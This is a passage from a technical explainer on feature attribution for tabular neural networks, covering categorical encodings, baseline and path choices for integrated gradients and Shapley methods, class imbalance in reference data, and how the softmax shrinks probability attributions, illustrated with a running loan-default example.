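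Sorting values into bins is another such transformation. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, kept a trained classifier fixed and sorted ages into 12 bins of equal width, representing everyone in a bin by its median age. For one person in US census data, the SHAP weight of age fell from 0.99 to 0.37, and age dropped from the most important feature to the fifth. Both explanations agreed with the classifier's prediction. Hwang and colleagues warn that a company could pick its bins to hide how much its model relies on age. Their classifiers were boosted trees, so the numbers don't carry over to gradient methods, but bins could be chosen to mislead there too, because any explanation computed from binned ages describes how the model treats the bin medians. If each bin instead gets its own column, the network no longer has a derivative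 with respect to age.

### Nothing lies halfway between two occupations

Ana's income can rise by one euro, but her self-employment code can only be 0 or 1. The network still computes an output for a code of 0.01, and backpropagation still returns a derivative, but the training data contain no intermediate codes against which to fit either one.

Consider two functions for the effect of self-employment on the default logit, with $s$ equal to 0 or 1:

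$$g(s) = 0.8\,s \qquad\qquad h(s) = 0.8\,s + 5\,s(1 - s)$$

The functions $g$ and $h$ agree for every possible applicant, because the extra term in $h$ vanishes at 0 and at 1, so no amount of loan data could show which is correct. The derivative of $g$ is 0.8 everywhere. The derivative of $h$ is 5.8 for an employee and −4.2 for someone self-employed, so self-employment would appear to lower Ana's risk if we used the plain gradient. Integrated gradients from employee to self-employed return 0.8 for both functions, as completeness requires when only one feature changes. They offer less protection when several features change together and interact, because the network's behaviour at $s = 0.5$ then affects how much of the total is attributed to each feature.

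Coding more than two categories in a single column adds a false order. If employees are coded as 1, the self-employed as 2, civil servants as 3 and seasonal workers as 4, the derivative is the rate at which the model's output changes per step along an arbitrarily ordered list.

One-hot encoding avoids imposing an order on the occupations by giving each one its own column. Ana has a 1 under self-employed and zeros elsewhere. Suppose the weights for the default logit are 0 for employees, 0.8 for the self-employed, −0.6 for civil servants and 0.3 for seasonal workers. Gradient times input gives her 0.8 for the active column and zero for the other three, as it does for any feature whose value is zero. Her logit would be 1.4 lower if she were a civil servant instead, but the scores don't show this. Most entries in a one-hot table are zeros, so they also receive no attribution.

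Even the 0.8 is less solid than it looks. Exactly one of the four columns is always 1, so adding 1 to all four weights and subtracting 1 from the bias leaves every logit unchanged:

| | Original weights | Shifted weights |
|---|---|---|
| Employee | 0 | 1.0 |
| Self-employed | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| Civil servant | −0.6 | 0.4 |
| Seasonal worker | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| Bias | 3 | 2 |
| Gradient times input, summed over the columns | 0.8 | 1.8 |
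| Integrated gradients from an employee, summed | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Training may produce either version. Gradient times input compares Ana with an applicant who has no occupation, and the training data contained no such applicant. When the baseline is a real occupation, or the share of borrowers in each occupation, the integrated gradients scores for the occupation columns have the same sum in both versions because the added constant cancels. The scores of the individual columns still depend on the version. With the shifted weights, the employee column gets −1.0 and the self-employed column gets +1.8.

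For a single categorical feature, the lender can also avoid derivatives. It can run the network once for each occupation, keeping Ana's other features unchanged, and report the differences in the logit. Four runs cover every possible change, and none uses an impossible applicant, such as one who is half employed.

### Adding the columns back together

The lender wants one score for occupation, and most analysts get it by adding up the scores of the occupation columns. Hwang and colleagues explain why separate scores confuse readers. If a table has one column for smokers and another for non-smokers, an explanation can attribute a patient's low risk of lung cancer both to being a non-smoker and to not being a smoker, or to only one of these.

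In integrated gradients, all the occupation columns move together along the line from the baseline to the input, and the sum of their scores is the part of the output change that comes from this joint movement. If the lender switches to dummy encoding, which drops one column because the others imply it, the sum stays the same as long as the function and the baseline occupation do.

Shapley values don't have this guarantee. *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models* (2021) calls the practice of adding the values of the columns "generally not justified and false". The four columns enter the game as four players instead of one, which changes the orders over which the method averages. In versions that switch columns independently, some steps also produce applicants with two occupations or none. The remedy, which *The Shapley Value of coalition of variables provides better explanations*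 (2021) also proposes, is to treat the columns as a coalition that always switches together. The coalition's value generally differs from the sum of the columns' separate values.

Another option is to keep only the largest score in each column, as Badger (2022) does in *Small Language Models for Tabular Data*. He writes each row as a string with a fixed number of characters per column and one-hot encodes every character. He then scores each character by averaging its absolute gradient times input with the effect of replacing it. When the output was ten times one column, most inputs had their highest score on the correct characters. Taking the maximum stops a column from gaining importance just because it is long, but it discards evidence spread over several digits. The absolute values also hide whether a feature raised or lowered the output.

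### Categories with few rows

The lender's 10,000 records include 2,000 self-employed borrowers and, say, 40 seasonal workers. In the single-layer network, one row changes the weight of an occupation column in proportion to

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_k} = (p - y)\,x_k$$

where $L$ is the training loss, $p$ is the predicted probability of default, and $y$ is 1 if the borrower defaulted and 0 otherwise. Whenever $x_k$ is zero, the row contributes nothing. The self-employed weight therefore gets information from 2,000 rows in each pass through the data, and the seasonal weight from 40. The same is true of the first-layer weights in a deeper network.

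Because only 1.5 per cent of borrowers default, a group of 40 with average risk would have 0.6 defaults on average, and more than half of such groups would have none. With no defaults, training keeps pushing the weight down, so its final value depends on when training stops and on any penalty for large weights. With one default, the standard error of the group's log-odds is about 1.0, compared with about 0.14 for the 2,000 self-employed borrowers if 50 of them defaulted. The seasonal weight is 0.3, but its true value could easily be zero or 0.8.

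An attribution method doesn't measure how reliable this weight is. A score near zero is ambiguous, since the network may have learned that the category makes no difference, or training may have barely moved the weight from its starting point. The lender can detect the problem by listing the number of borrowers and defaults next to each category's score. It can also draw new samples of rows, retrain, and check whether the sign stays the same. Retraining on the same rows with new random starting weights isn't enough, because every network would be trained on the same 40 people.

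Many analysts merge small categories into "other", which gives the weight more data, but the explanation then describes the merged group instead of the original categories. Hwang and colleagues note that merging produces arbitrary groupings. In their experiments with boosted trees, merging White people with either Asian or Black people could reduce the importance of race to almost zero. If a lender merges seasonal workers with airline pilots, it gets a steadier score for a group that may have no common risk.

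### Koenen and Wright's simulations

How much scaling and encoding matter in trained networks is an empirical question, and Koenen and Wright tested it on data where they knew the true effect of every feature. They generated each outcome as a sum of separate effects plus noise:

$$Y = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,g(X_1) + \dots + \beta_p\,g(X_p) + \varepsilon$$

In the main study, 12 features had equally strong effects. Numeric features followed normal distributions, and $g$ was linear, piecewise linear or discontinuous. Categorical features had 4 or 12 levels, with effects evenly spaced from −1 to 1. Koenen and Wright trained ReLU networks with three hidden layers and repeated every setting 200 times. They then correlated each feature's attributions on 1,000 test rows with its true contributions $\beta_j\,g(x_j)$.

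They compared three treatments of numeric features: no scaling, z-scores, and division by the largest absolute value. For categories, they compared four encodings: integer labels, one-hot columns, dummy columns, and binary encoding, which writes each category's number in binary and gives each digit a column. When an encoding produced several columns for a feature, they added the columns' scores.

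The methods fell into four groups according to what they measure. The last column of the table comes from a separate study of feature importance.

| Group | Methods | Correlation with true effects | Separating important from unimportant features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction-sensitive | Plain gradient, SmoothGrad | Poor throughout, and negative for some categories | Nearly perfect for linear effects and categories, except SmoothGrad on categories |
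| Fixed-reference | Gradient times input, LRP | Nearly as good as the best for linear effects and categories, much worse for nonlinear effects | Generally worse, with serious trouble on nonlinear effects |
| Reference-based | Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT | High when the baseline is the feature averages | Clearly weaker than the Shapley-based group |
| Shapley-based | Expected gradients, DeepSHAP | High throughout | The most reliable overall |

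Most methods agreed once the numbers were converted to z-scores and the categories had a common encoding such as one-hot. The exceptions were the plain-gradient methods and a variant of LRP that weights positive and negative relevance differently. That variant did poorly and was close to guessing on nonlinear effects. Leaving the data unscaled or dividing by the maximum worsened the results of methods that measure from zero, and more so as the effects became more complex. Encoding categories as integers caused the same problem. Using the feature averages as the baseline fixed it, as the algebra of shifted zero points would suggest.

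The networks also learned better from some encodings than from others. With 12 levels, they explained 48 per cent of the variance in the outcome under one-hot encoding but only 37 per cent under integer labels. Part of one-hot encoding's advantage may therefore come from a better model.

In a second study, Koenen and Wright varied the strength of the effects, assigning four features to each of the strengths 0.1, 0.4 and 1. Reference-based and Shapley-based methods tracked the true effects in every setting, and the Shapley-based ones were generally better on weak and medium effects. Gradient times input reached only moderate correlations for nonlinear effects.

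The plain gradient had strongly negative correlations for yes/no features, which Koenen and Wright attributed to unusual behaviour of the network around 0 and 1. The function $h$ shows how this can happen. Its slope is 5.8 where the true effect is 0 and −4.2 where the effect is 0.8, so the correlation between slope and effect is exactly −1. Any function whose slope is even slightly greater at 0 than at 1 would give the same result.

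The plain gradient's failure on linear numeric features is weak evidence against the method, because its score for a linear effect is constant apart from noise from the network. A fairer test is whether it can identify which features matter at all. In their third study, Koenen and Wright simulated 20 features, only ten of which affected the outcome. They ranked the features by absolute score for each test row and counted how many of the top ten affected the outcome, repeating the study 500 times for different amounts of training data.

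Here the plain gradient separated the two kinds of feature almost perfectly for linear effects and categories, even when the network had little training data. Both it and SmoothGrad also did very well on nonlinear effects with small samples, but DeepSHAP did better on these effects when data were plentiful. Integrated gradients measured from the averages did worse because they give a feature a score of zero when its value is average. For example, a 45-year-old applicant at the lender has exactly the average age, so her age scores zero, although the network uses age for everyone. The plain gradient gives her age the same score as everyone else's, −0.05.

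So a lender who wants to know whether the network uses age at all has good reason to look at plain gradients, but Ana, who wants to know how age affected her own score, does not. This result depends on the features having comparable units, however. Koenen and Wright drew every numeric feature with a variance between 0.9 and 1.1, so even their unscaled data had no columns that differed in scale as much as income in euros and a count of late payments. With such columns, the factor of 16,000 would have distorted a ranking by plain gradients. Koenen and Wright's correlations couldn't have revealed this problem, because they compare scores within one feature and ignore its scale.

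The simulations covered only regression and left out correlated features and interactions, which later benchmarks include. Koenen and Wright consider the restriction to regression negligible because most methods explain a classifier's output before the softmax. That is reasonable for logits but not for attributions of probabilities. The simulations also made all levels of a category equally common. Even with 12 levels, each had about 110 training rows on average, so the study doesn't test attributions for a level as rare as the lender's 40 seasonal workers.

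### Attention scores for categories

Some tabular networks provide a second source of scores. *From Latent Biomarkers to Clinical Rules* (Lotfian Delouee, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) uses a transformer that turns each feature of a patient's record into a vector, called a token. Numeric features pass through a linear layer, while each category has its own learned vector. The network repeatedly mixes the tokens in proportions, called attention weights, that it computes for each patient. An additional token, CLS, collects a summary of the patient.

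Lotfian Delouee and colleagues aim to find simple rules for clinicians. They first use a decision tree to find rules in the summary, such as "coordinate 5 above 0.44", and then look for the measurements that drive the coordinates in the rule. For numeric features, they multiply the absolute derivative of each coordinate with respect to the feature by the feature's absolute value. They describe gradients as undefined for categorical inputs, so they also use the attention from CLS to each feature, which is available for both numeric and categorical features. They normalise the two sets of scores, average them, and pass the top five features to a small decision tree, which produces a rule in clinical terms.

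These rules did better than rules mined directly from the measurements on five of six datasets. On a diabetes survey of 253,680 people, average accuracy, with the two classes weighted equally, rose from 0.53 to 0.76. But this is evidence about the final rules rather than the feature ranking, because the small tree itself chooses at most a few of the five features and can make up for a mediocre ranking. Lotfian Delouee and colleagues report no run with attention alone, gradients alone or five random features. They show that the ranking stays stable across four network sizes, but on a dataset whose eight features are all numeric.

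Attention may not measure what a category contributes. An attention weight sets how much of a token's vector goes into the summary, but a large weight has no effect if later layers ignore that vector. The weight also has no sign and is the same for every coordinate of the summary. After the first layer, the occupation token contains information from other features, so attention to it may partly reflect income. Lotfian Delouee and colleagues accept that attention is not sufficient as an explanation, so they combine it with gradients.

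Averaging gradient and attention scores creates a problem of scale like the one with units. In a table with 5 numeric and 15 categorical features, all equally important by every measure, each numeric feature gets a gradient score of 0.2, because these scores sum to 1 over the numeric features. Each feature gets an attention score of 0.05, because these scores sum to 1 over all 20. The average for a numeric feature is 0.125. A categorical feature has only its attention score, so it gets 0.05, or 0.025 if the missing gradient counts as zero. The numeric features take the top five places only because there are fewer of them.

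Rare categories are still a problem because their vectors get as little training as their one-hot weights would. Categories that first appear after training share a reserved "unknown" token. No training row contains this token, so its vector stays close to its random starting values. The attention weight for a patient in one of these new categories looks as precise as any other, even though it depends on this nearly untrained vector.

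The network has no derivative with respect to a category's code, but it has one with respect to the vector assigned to that code. An analyst can run integrated gradients from the baseline category's vector to the vector for the patient's category and add up the attributions across coordinates, although the points in between again correspond to no category. Swapping the category and rerunning the network avoids those points. If the features with high attention are not the ones whose swaps change the summary most, attention is a poor guide to what the network uses.

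## Choosing the baseline and the path

Ana's age lowered her default logit by 2.0 when the baseline was all zeros, but raised it by 0.25 when it was the average applicant. Averages did better as baselines in Koenen and Wright's simulations, but the right baseline also depends on what the reader wants to know. The path from the baseline to the applicant is a separate choice. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, point out that the two endpoints fix the sum of the attributions, while the path determines how that sum is split among the features.

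### A table has no black image

For photographs, the usual baseline is a black image, which shows no object and so seems to contain no information. *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions* (Haug, Zürn and colleagues, 2021) describes a baseline as the roughly neutral value that a feature would take if it were missing. A pixel value of 0 may fit that description, but in a column that codes four categories as 0, 1, 2 and 3, 0 is one of the categories. In the lender's original table, where a single column codes employees as 0 and the self-employed as 1, a row of zeros describes an employee with no income and an age of 0. With one-hot columns, the same row specifies no occupation.

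Zero remains a common default baseline. *XAI-Units* (2025), a benchmark for explanation methods, uses it unless otherwise specified because people typically consider it neutral. In tabular data, the meaning of zero depends on the preprocessing. In a lender's data, for example, an all-zero baseline represents the average applicant if the columns are z-scored, but an applicant with the lowest income and the lowest age in the data if each column is scaled from 0 to 1.

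Black is not always neutral in images either. Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, studied recordings of pressure in the oesophagus, where low values can be a sign of disease. A baseline of zero matches those values, so the factor $x_i - x_i'$ removes their scores. The same happens to Carl, the 20-year-old with no income. His income contributes nothing to his default logit against a baseline of zero, but it contributes +3.0 against the average applicant, more than his age and occupation together.

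The choice of baseline also affects how well integrated gradients do in tests on photographs. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports a test score of 0.16 with a black image, 0.27 with an image of average colour and 0.30 with a blurred copy of the photograph. Higher scores are better.

### One applicant, three answers

Suppose a company's score contains the term 0.05 × age, and its average applicant is 40. For a 40-year-old, the attribution of age is 0.05 × (40 − baseline age):

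| Baseline age | Attribution | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | How many points does the age term add to the score? |
| 25 | 0.75 | How much higher does this applicant score than a 25-year-old, because of age? |
| 40 | 0 | How does age set this applicant apart from the average applicant? |

An engineer checking the score's arithmetic may want the first answer. An applicant who asks why a 25-year-old colleague got a different result needs the second. The third suits a manager who wants to know what is unusual about this application.

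### Four kinds of baseline

| Baseline | Cost per applicant | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| All zeros | One path, usually 20 to 300 gradients | May describe an impossible row |
| Feature averages | Same | Any feature at its average scores zero, and an average of categories is not a category |
| A member of another class | Same, plus a search for a suitable row | The scores depend on which row the analyst picks |
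| Many sampled rows (expected gradients) | One gradient per draw, often with dozens or hundreds of draws | Random error, and a reference group dominated by the most common class |

A baseline from another class helps explain why an applicant did not get that class's outcome. Ben, the self-employed 22-year-old with an income of 1,000 euros, has a 0.64 probability of default. Ana's default logit is 3.3 lower than his. With Ben as the baseline, integrated gradients attribute −2.4 of this difference to her higher income, −0.9 to her age, and nothing to occupation, because both are self-employed. With the average applicant as the baseline, occupation had the largest score of the three.

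Geiger and colleagues require such a baseline to give the network almost no evidence of the class, to be a plausible input, and to be close to the input being explained. They used generative models to produce healthy versions of diseased scans, and these baselines gave more faithful attributions than the standard ones on three medical image datasets. They also prove that if the baseline differs from the input only in the features that cause the prediction, all other features score zero. This follows from the factor $x_i - x_i'$, and it assumes that someone has already identified those causal features. An earlier study applied the idea to tabular medical records but, as Geiger and colleagues note, did not compare it with other baselines.

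The lender can search its records for the most similar borrower who defaulted, so it doesn't need a generative model. But which borrower is most similar depends on how the columns are scaled, so the search has the same unit problem.

Expected gradients avoid relying on one row, but sampling adds noise. Suppose the ages of the company's applicants have a standard deviation of 12 years. The age attribution from a single sampled row then has a standard deviation of 0.05 × 12 = 0.6. Averaging 64 draws gives a standard error of 0.6/√64 = 0.075, so the 40-year-old might receive +0.1 in one run and −0.05 in the next, when the true value is 0. More draws shrink the error. Using the same draws for every applicant leaves the error the same size but stops it from creating differences between applicants.

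An average can also hide how much the attributions vary between references. When the 40-year-old is compared with applicants aged 25, 40 and 55, age gets scores of 0.75, 0 and −0.75, but expected gradients give only the mean, 0. The company could print the spread next to the mean.

Some researchers define a neutral reference by the network's output instead of its input. *FRInGe* (2026) takes "no information" to mean maximum entropy, where the network assigns every class the same probability. It places the reference among the predicted distributions, so no one has to choose an input by hand. Translating such a reference back into a row can produce impossible values. In the lender's network, the only self-employed applicant for whom all three outcomes are equally likely has an income of 5,000 euros a month and an age of −60.

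### Which baselines did well on tables

Haug and colleagues compared six kinds of baseline on five tabular datasets, using integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and two versions of SHAP. They replaced the highest-attributed features with random noise and measured the drop in the classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall. A steep drop suggests that the classifier relies on those features.

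No baseline was best everywhere. Baselines drawn from the training data and copies of the input with added Gaussian noise generally did well, and a constant and a blurred row were competitive. Values drawn uniformly from each feature's range and the row furthest from the input often struggled to beat randomly chosen features. Haug and colleagues suggest that these last two baselines produce values unlike the real data.

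The success of the constant baseline is weak evidence for using zero on raw data, because Haug and colleagues had converted the numeric columns to z-scores, where zero is the average. A good result in this test also doesn't make the scores meaningful to a reader. With a noisy copy of the input as the baseline, the reference age for a 40-year-old might be 38 or 42, so age would score +0.1 or −0.1 by chance. The sign therefore has no useful meaning, though large weights still tend to produce large scores, which may be enough to rank the features.

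### Impossible applicants along the way

With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients averages the network's gradients along a straight line from that baseline to Ana's actual values. A tenth of the way along, the input describes a four-year-old who earns 300 euros a month and is 10 per cent self-employed. The age is below 18 for the first 45 per cent of the path. The lender has no borrowers that young, so training did nothing to make the gradients there sensible, yet they count as much as those near Ana's actual values.

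A realistic baseline fixes the problem with the number of children but not the mixed occupations. Halfway between an employee and a self-employed applicant, a single occupation column equals 0.5, and with one-hot encoding both occupations' columns equal 0.5. Expected gradients have the same problem, because each line connects two real rows but the points between them may be impossible. Using a baseline with the applicant's occupation avoids the mixture, but occupation then scores zero. The lender can measure its effect separately by switching the occupation and running the network again.

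These impossible points can change the result even when the network is right about every possible applicant. Let $d$ be an applicant's existing debt in units of 10,000 euros, and let $s$ be 1 for the self-employed and 0 for employees. Consider two functions:

$$g = d\,s \qquad\qquad h = d\,s^2$$

The functions $g$ and $h$ give the same output for every possible applicant, because $s^2 = s$ when $s$ is 0 or 1. For a self-employed applicant with a debt of 1 and a baseline employee with no debt, both features equal $\alpha$ along the straight path, as $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1. For $g$, each feature receives $\int_0^1 \alpha\,d\alpha = 1/2$. For $h$, debt receives $\int_0^1 \alpha^2\,d\alpha = 1/3$ and self-employment receives $\int_0^1 2\alpha^2\,d\alpha = 2/3$.

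### Integrated gradients and baseline Shapley

Baseline Shapley is the Shapley value measured from a single baseline row. It avoids the points in between, because each feature switches directly to the applicant's value. With two features, the attribution of the first is

$$a_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[f(x_1, x_2') - f(x_1', x_2')\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[f(x_1, x_2) - f(x_1', x_2)\big]$$

This formula gives debt and self-employment one half each, for both $g$ and $h$, because it uses only the four combinations of the endpoint values.

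The function $x_1 x_2^2$ comes from *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2022), which uses it to show where the two methods differ for numeric features. They agree whenever the function is a sum of separate effects, and also on plain products such as $x_1 x_2$. They disagree on $x_1 x_2^2$ because Integrated Gradients follows a straight path and takes account of how the output curves between the endpoints. If both features are numeric, intermediate values can occur, and neither answer is wrong.

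Feng and colleagues also checked how much this matters in trained networks. They generated 10,000 rows, trained ReLU networks, and compared the methods on 100 inputs. When the true function was a sum of separate effects, the methods should have agreed exactly, and they differed only slightly on the trained networks. When the true function contained interactions, the methods differed more, but not much more than they did on the true function. They conclude that the choice is mostly a matter of convenience, and they prefer baseline Shapley because it also works for tree-based models.

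The simulations are less reassuring for tables with categorical features, because every simulated feature was numeric. Each was drawn independently and uniformly from −1 to 2, and the baseline was the midpoint, so the straight paths never left the region the training data covered.

The computation needed for exact Baseline Shapley values grows quickly with the number of features, and 30 features require about a billion runs of the network. Switching features one at a time can also create unlikely rows, such as a 19-year-old with another applicant's 30 years of work experience.

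### Reveal-IG: narrowing a distribution

Murphy and Shrestha (2026), in *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, show a further problem with straight paths. They moved a bump in a function of two features around a circle while explaining the output at a fixed point far from the bump. The attributions from integrated gradients changed substantially whenever the bump crossed the line between the baseline and that point. Murphy and Shrestha call such effects "shadows".

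Their method, Reveal-IG, changes what moves along the path. It starts by treating the applicant as almost unknown, so that age could be nearly any age in the training data. It then narrows the possibilities until they concentrate around the applicant's real age, and does the same for the other features. At each stage, the probability of drawing a value $z$ for feature $i$ is

$$q_i(z) \propto p_i(z)\, e^{-(z - x_i)^2/\tau_i}$$

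where $p_i(z)$ is the share of training rows with that value, $x_i$ is the applicant's value, and the "temperature" $\tau_i$ sets the width. The method draws a value for each feature, runs the network on the assembled row, and averages the output over many such rows. If $G$ is this average, the attribution of feature $i$ adds up the changes in $G$ caused by lowering that feature's temperature:

$$a_i = \int \frac{\partial G}{\partial \tau_i}\, d\tau_i$$

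The temperatures fall at rates that reveal every feature at the same relative pace. Only the probabilities change, so the method does not require the network's derivative with respect to a feature and also works for tree-based models.

When a model adds up separate feature effects, the result is nearly the same as comparing each effect with its average. If the training ages are 25, 40 and 55 in equal numbers, the term 0.05 × age averages 2.0 at the start of the path and ends near 2.75 for a 55-year-old, so age receives an attribution of about +0.75. The difference from other methods comes from interactions between features.

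Murphy and Shrestha tested Reveal-IG on three regression datasets: bicycle rentals, Californian house prices and wine quality. For each they trained a network with two hidden layers and explained 1,000 test rows. Integrated gradients used the training average as the baseline. There were four measures:

- Directional insertion starts from a reference and reveals features from the most positive attribution to the most negative, then in the opposite order. The predictions should differ widely between the two orders.
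- Sufficiency keeps the top 20 per cent of features, sets the others to their averages, and measures how far the prediction moves. Lower is better.
- Comprehensiveness replaces the top features instead. Here a larger change is better.
- Maximum sensitivity is the largest change in the attributions when the input moves slightly. Lower is better.

The table includes KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values from the network's outputs alone.

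| Dataset and measure | Integrated gradients | Expected gradients | KernelSHAP | Reveal-IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycles: insertion | 0.82 | 0.64 | 1.01 | 0.97 |
| Bicycles: sufficiency | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| Bicycles: comprehensiveness | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Bicycles: sensitivity | 6.4 | 38.4 | 4.1 | 2.5 |
| Houses: insertion | 2.23 | 2.13 | 2.35 | 2.18 |
| Houses: sufficiency | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
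| Houses: comprehensiveness | 1.01 | 1.05 | 1.02 | 1.07 |
| Houses: sensitivity | 13.9 | 28.1 | 8.6 | 6.8 |
| Wine: insertion | 1.37 | 1.12 | 1.51 | 1.44 |
| Wine: sufficiency | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Wine: comprehensiveness | 0.89 | 0.85 | 1.01 | 0.93 |
| Wine: sensitivity | 5.5 | 18.8 | 3.9 | 2.2 |

Reveal-IG was clearly more stable than integrated gradients on all three datasets. On the other three measures, it was clearly better only for bicycles. For houses and wine, the two methods' 95 per cent confidence intervals overlap. KernelSHAP had the best directional insertion on every dataset, although Murphy and Shrestha note that sufficiency and comprehensiveness favour methods that replace features.

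Stability alone is weak evidence that an explanation is good. LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs around one input, was the most stable method on the bicycle data at 2.0, but its directional insertion was only 0.08. Sampling probably explains part of the high sensitivity of expected gradients, since each explanation used only 64 random training rows.

Reveal-IG took about 1.5 seconds per explanation on the bicycle data, compared with 1 to 3 milliseconds for integrated gradients. At these rates, explaining the lender's 10,000 records would take about four hours instead of less than a minute. Reveal-IG's attributions add up to a difference between two average outputs, which is close but not exactly equal to the applicant's own prediction minus a reference.

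Reveal-IG uses only values that appear in the training data, so a single occupation column would never hold a value between two occupations. But it draws each feature independently, so it can combine an age of 19 with 30 years of work experience. If occupation is one-hot encoded, drawing each column independently could give a person two occupations or none. Murphy and Shrestha treated every feature as numeric and mentioned a version for categorical features but did not test it.

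### When replacing features favours one class

LIME and SHAP replace some of an input's features and record how the prediction changes, which assumes that the replacement itself is neutral. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) show in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* that it may not be. Their classifier correctly detected a tumour in a brain scan, but classified the same scan as healthy when they blacked out irrelevant parts and left the tumour visible. Across many scans, the errors were consistently skewed towards "healthy", a pattern called missingness bias.

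To measure it, Sridhar and colleagues replace random features and compare the predicted classes before and after. If $p_c$ is the share of complete inputs that the model assigns to class $c$, and $q_c$ is the share after replacement, the bias is the Kullback–Leibler divergence

$$D = \sum_c q_c \ln \frac{q_c}{p_c}$$

which is zero if the shares stay the same. A small $D$ can hide a large change in a rare class. If a model assigns 5 per cent of applicants to "default" and none after replacement, $D$ is only $\ln(1/0.95) = 0.05$. If the class had covered half of the applicants and vanished, $D$ would be 0.69. A lender should therefore also compare the number of predicted defaults before and after.

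Their remedy, MCal, leaves the model unchanged and adjusts its logits $z$ to $Wz + b$. It chooses $W$ and $b$ so that predictions on incomplete inputs match the model's predictions on the complete ones. With three classes, there are only 12 parameters to fit, and every local optimum of the fitting problem is global. Sridhar and colleagues report that MCal often reduced the bias more than retraining did. On the brain scans, it also improved the explanations from LIME and SHAP.

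The tabular part of the study used boosted trees on three medical datasets and replaced features with their averages. It didn't test integrated gradients, which also start from a replaced input. If the model favours one class near the baseline, that would affect the attributions, but nobody has measured by how much.

A shift towards the common class can be correct. If an applicant's income, age and occupation are unknown, the best guess is that they will repay on time. MCal trains the model to reproduce its prediction from the full input even when the replaced features held the evidence for it, and the resulting scores explain the adjusted model.

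### An average made of the majority

The network gives the lender's average applicant a default probability of 0.012, compared with Ana's 0.016, so this baseline is in effect a borrower who repays. Attributions against it can explain how Ana's risk differs from a typical borrower's, but not what keeps her risk low, because the baseline's risk is also low. Using the logit instead of the probability helps with small numbers but doesn't change this comparison.

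Defaulters are too rare to affect the average much. Suppose they earn 1,200 euros a month on average, and everyone else earns 2,520. Since only 1.5 per cent of borrowers defaulted, the overall average is 2,500 euros. If defaulters made up half of the reference group, it would be 1,860. For a borrower who earns 2,000 euros, income adds 0.60 to the default logit when the baseline is 2,500 euros and subtracts 0.17 when it is 1,860. The choice of baseline therefore determines whether income counts for or against this borrower, even though the network is the same.

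Sampled rows have the same imbalance. A random sample of 100 of the lender's records contains 1.5 defaulters on average, and about one such sample in five contains none.

Liu, Ning and colleagues (2022), in *Balanced background and explanation data are needed in explaining deep learning models*, recommend drawing half the reference rows from each class. They tested this with DeepSHAP on a network that predicted deaths among intensive-care patients, 8.8 per cent of whom died. They argue that a reference group made up mostly of survivors has a much lower average prediction, which probably overstates the scores of patients who died. With the original mix, a plot of the scores contained 14 points that broke the general trend, such as an older patient whose age seemed to lower the risk. With a balanced reference group, only three such points remained.

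To test the feature rankings, Liu and colleagues trained new networks on only the top-ranked features. With three features, the area under the ROC curve rose from 0.733 to 0.747 when the ranking came from balanced references. With nine, it was 0.812 under either ranking. The gain with three features is small compared with the uncertainty in the full network's result, which had a 95 per cent interval from 0.814 to 0.841.

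The disappearance of odd points is also hard to interpret. If a network's output is a sum of separate effects, a new reference group moves every patient's score for a feature by the same amount, so it cannot move an isolated point closer to the others. The points must have moved because of interactions between features or errors in DeepSHAP's approximation. The original scores correctly measure the distance from a group in which most patients survived, so they are not overstated in any absolute sense. Scores computed with a balanced group measure the distance from one in which half died, so readers need to know which group the analyst used.

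## Choosing the output to explain when a class has low probability

After choosing whom to compare Ana with, the lender must choose which output to explain. Attributions of the probability can be too small to interpret, like the slope of −0.03 for her income, and attributions of the logit can change while every prediction stays the same.

### How the softmax shrinks a score

Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula gives

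$$\ln p_c = z_c - \ln \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

The derivative of the last term is the average of all the logit slopes, weighted by the class probabilities. The derivative of $\ln p_c$ is the derivative of $p_c$ divided by $p_c$, so multiplying both sides by $p_c$ gives

$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial x_i} = p_c\left(\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x_i} - \sum_k p_k \frac{\partial z_k}{\partial x_i}\right)$$

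A model with one feature might give three classes probabilities of 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01, with logit slopes of 1, −1 and 2 respectively. The average of the slopes, weighted by probability, is then 0.60 × 1 − 0.39 × 1 + 0.01 × 2 = 0.23.

| Class | Probability | Logit slope | Logit slope minus 0.23 | Probability slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 1 | 0.77 | 0.462 |
| B | 0.39 | −1 | −1.23 | −0.480 |
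| C | 0.01 | 2 | 1.77 | 0.018 |

Class C's logit has the steepest slope, but its probability slope is 26 times smaller than class A's. The three probability slopes sum to zero because the probabilities always sum to one.

Subtracting the average can also reverse a sign. *ECSEL* (2026), which presents a classifier built from explicit equations, states that a proportional increase in a feature raises a class's probability only if the feature's slope for that class exceeds the weighted average. For Ben, the 22-year-old with a 0.64 probability of default, each additional thousand euros of income lowers the logit for late payment by 0.1. His probability of late payment still rises, at a rate of 0.12, because income lowers his default logit much faster.

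### Confident predictions and two-class networks

Separating class $c$ from the others puts the formula in another form:

$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial x_i} = p_c(1-p_c)\left(\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x_i} - \sum_{k\neq c} \alpha_k \frac{\partial z_k}{\partial x_i}\right), \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{p_k}{1-p_c}$$

The factor $p_c(1-p_c)$ is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5, and 0.0099 at both 0.01 and 0.99, so a nearly certain class has the same problem as a nearly impossible one. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (Cai, 2025) shows an image of an axolotl that a network classified correctly with a probability above $1 - 10^{-15}$. Grad-CAM highlighted the animal when it was applied to the logit, but not when it was applied to the probability.

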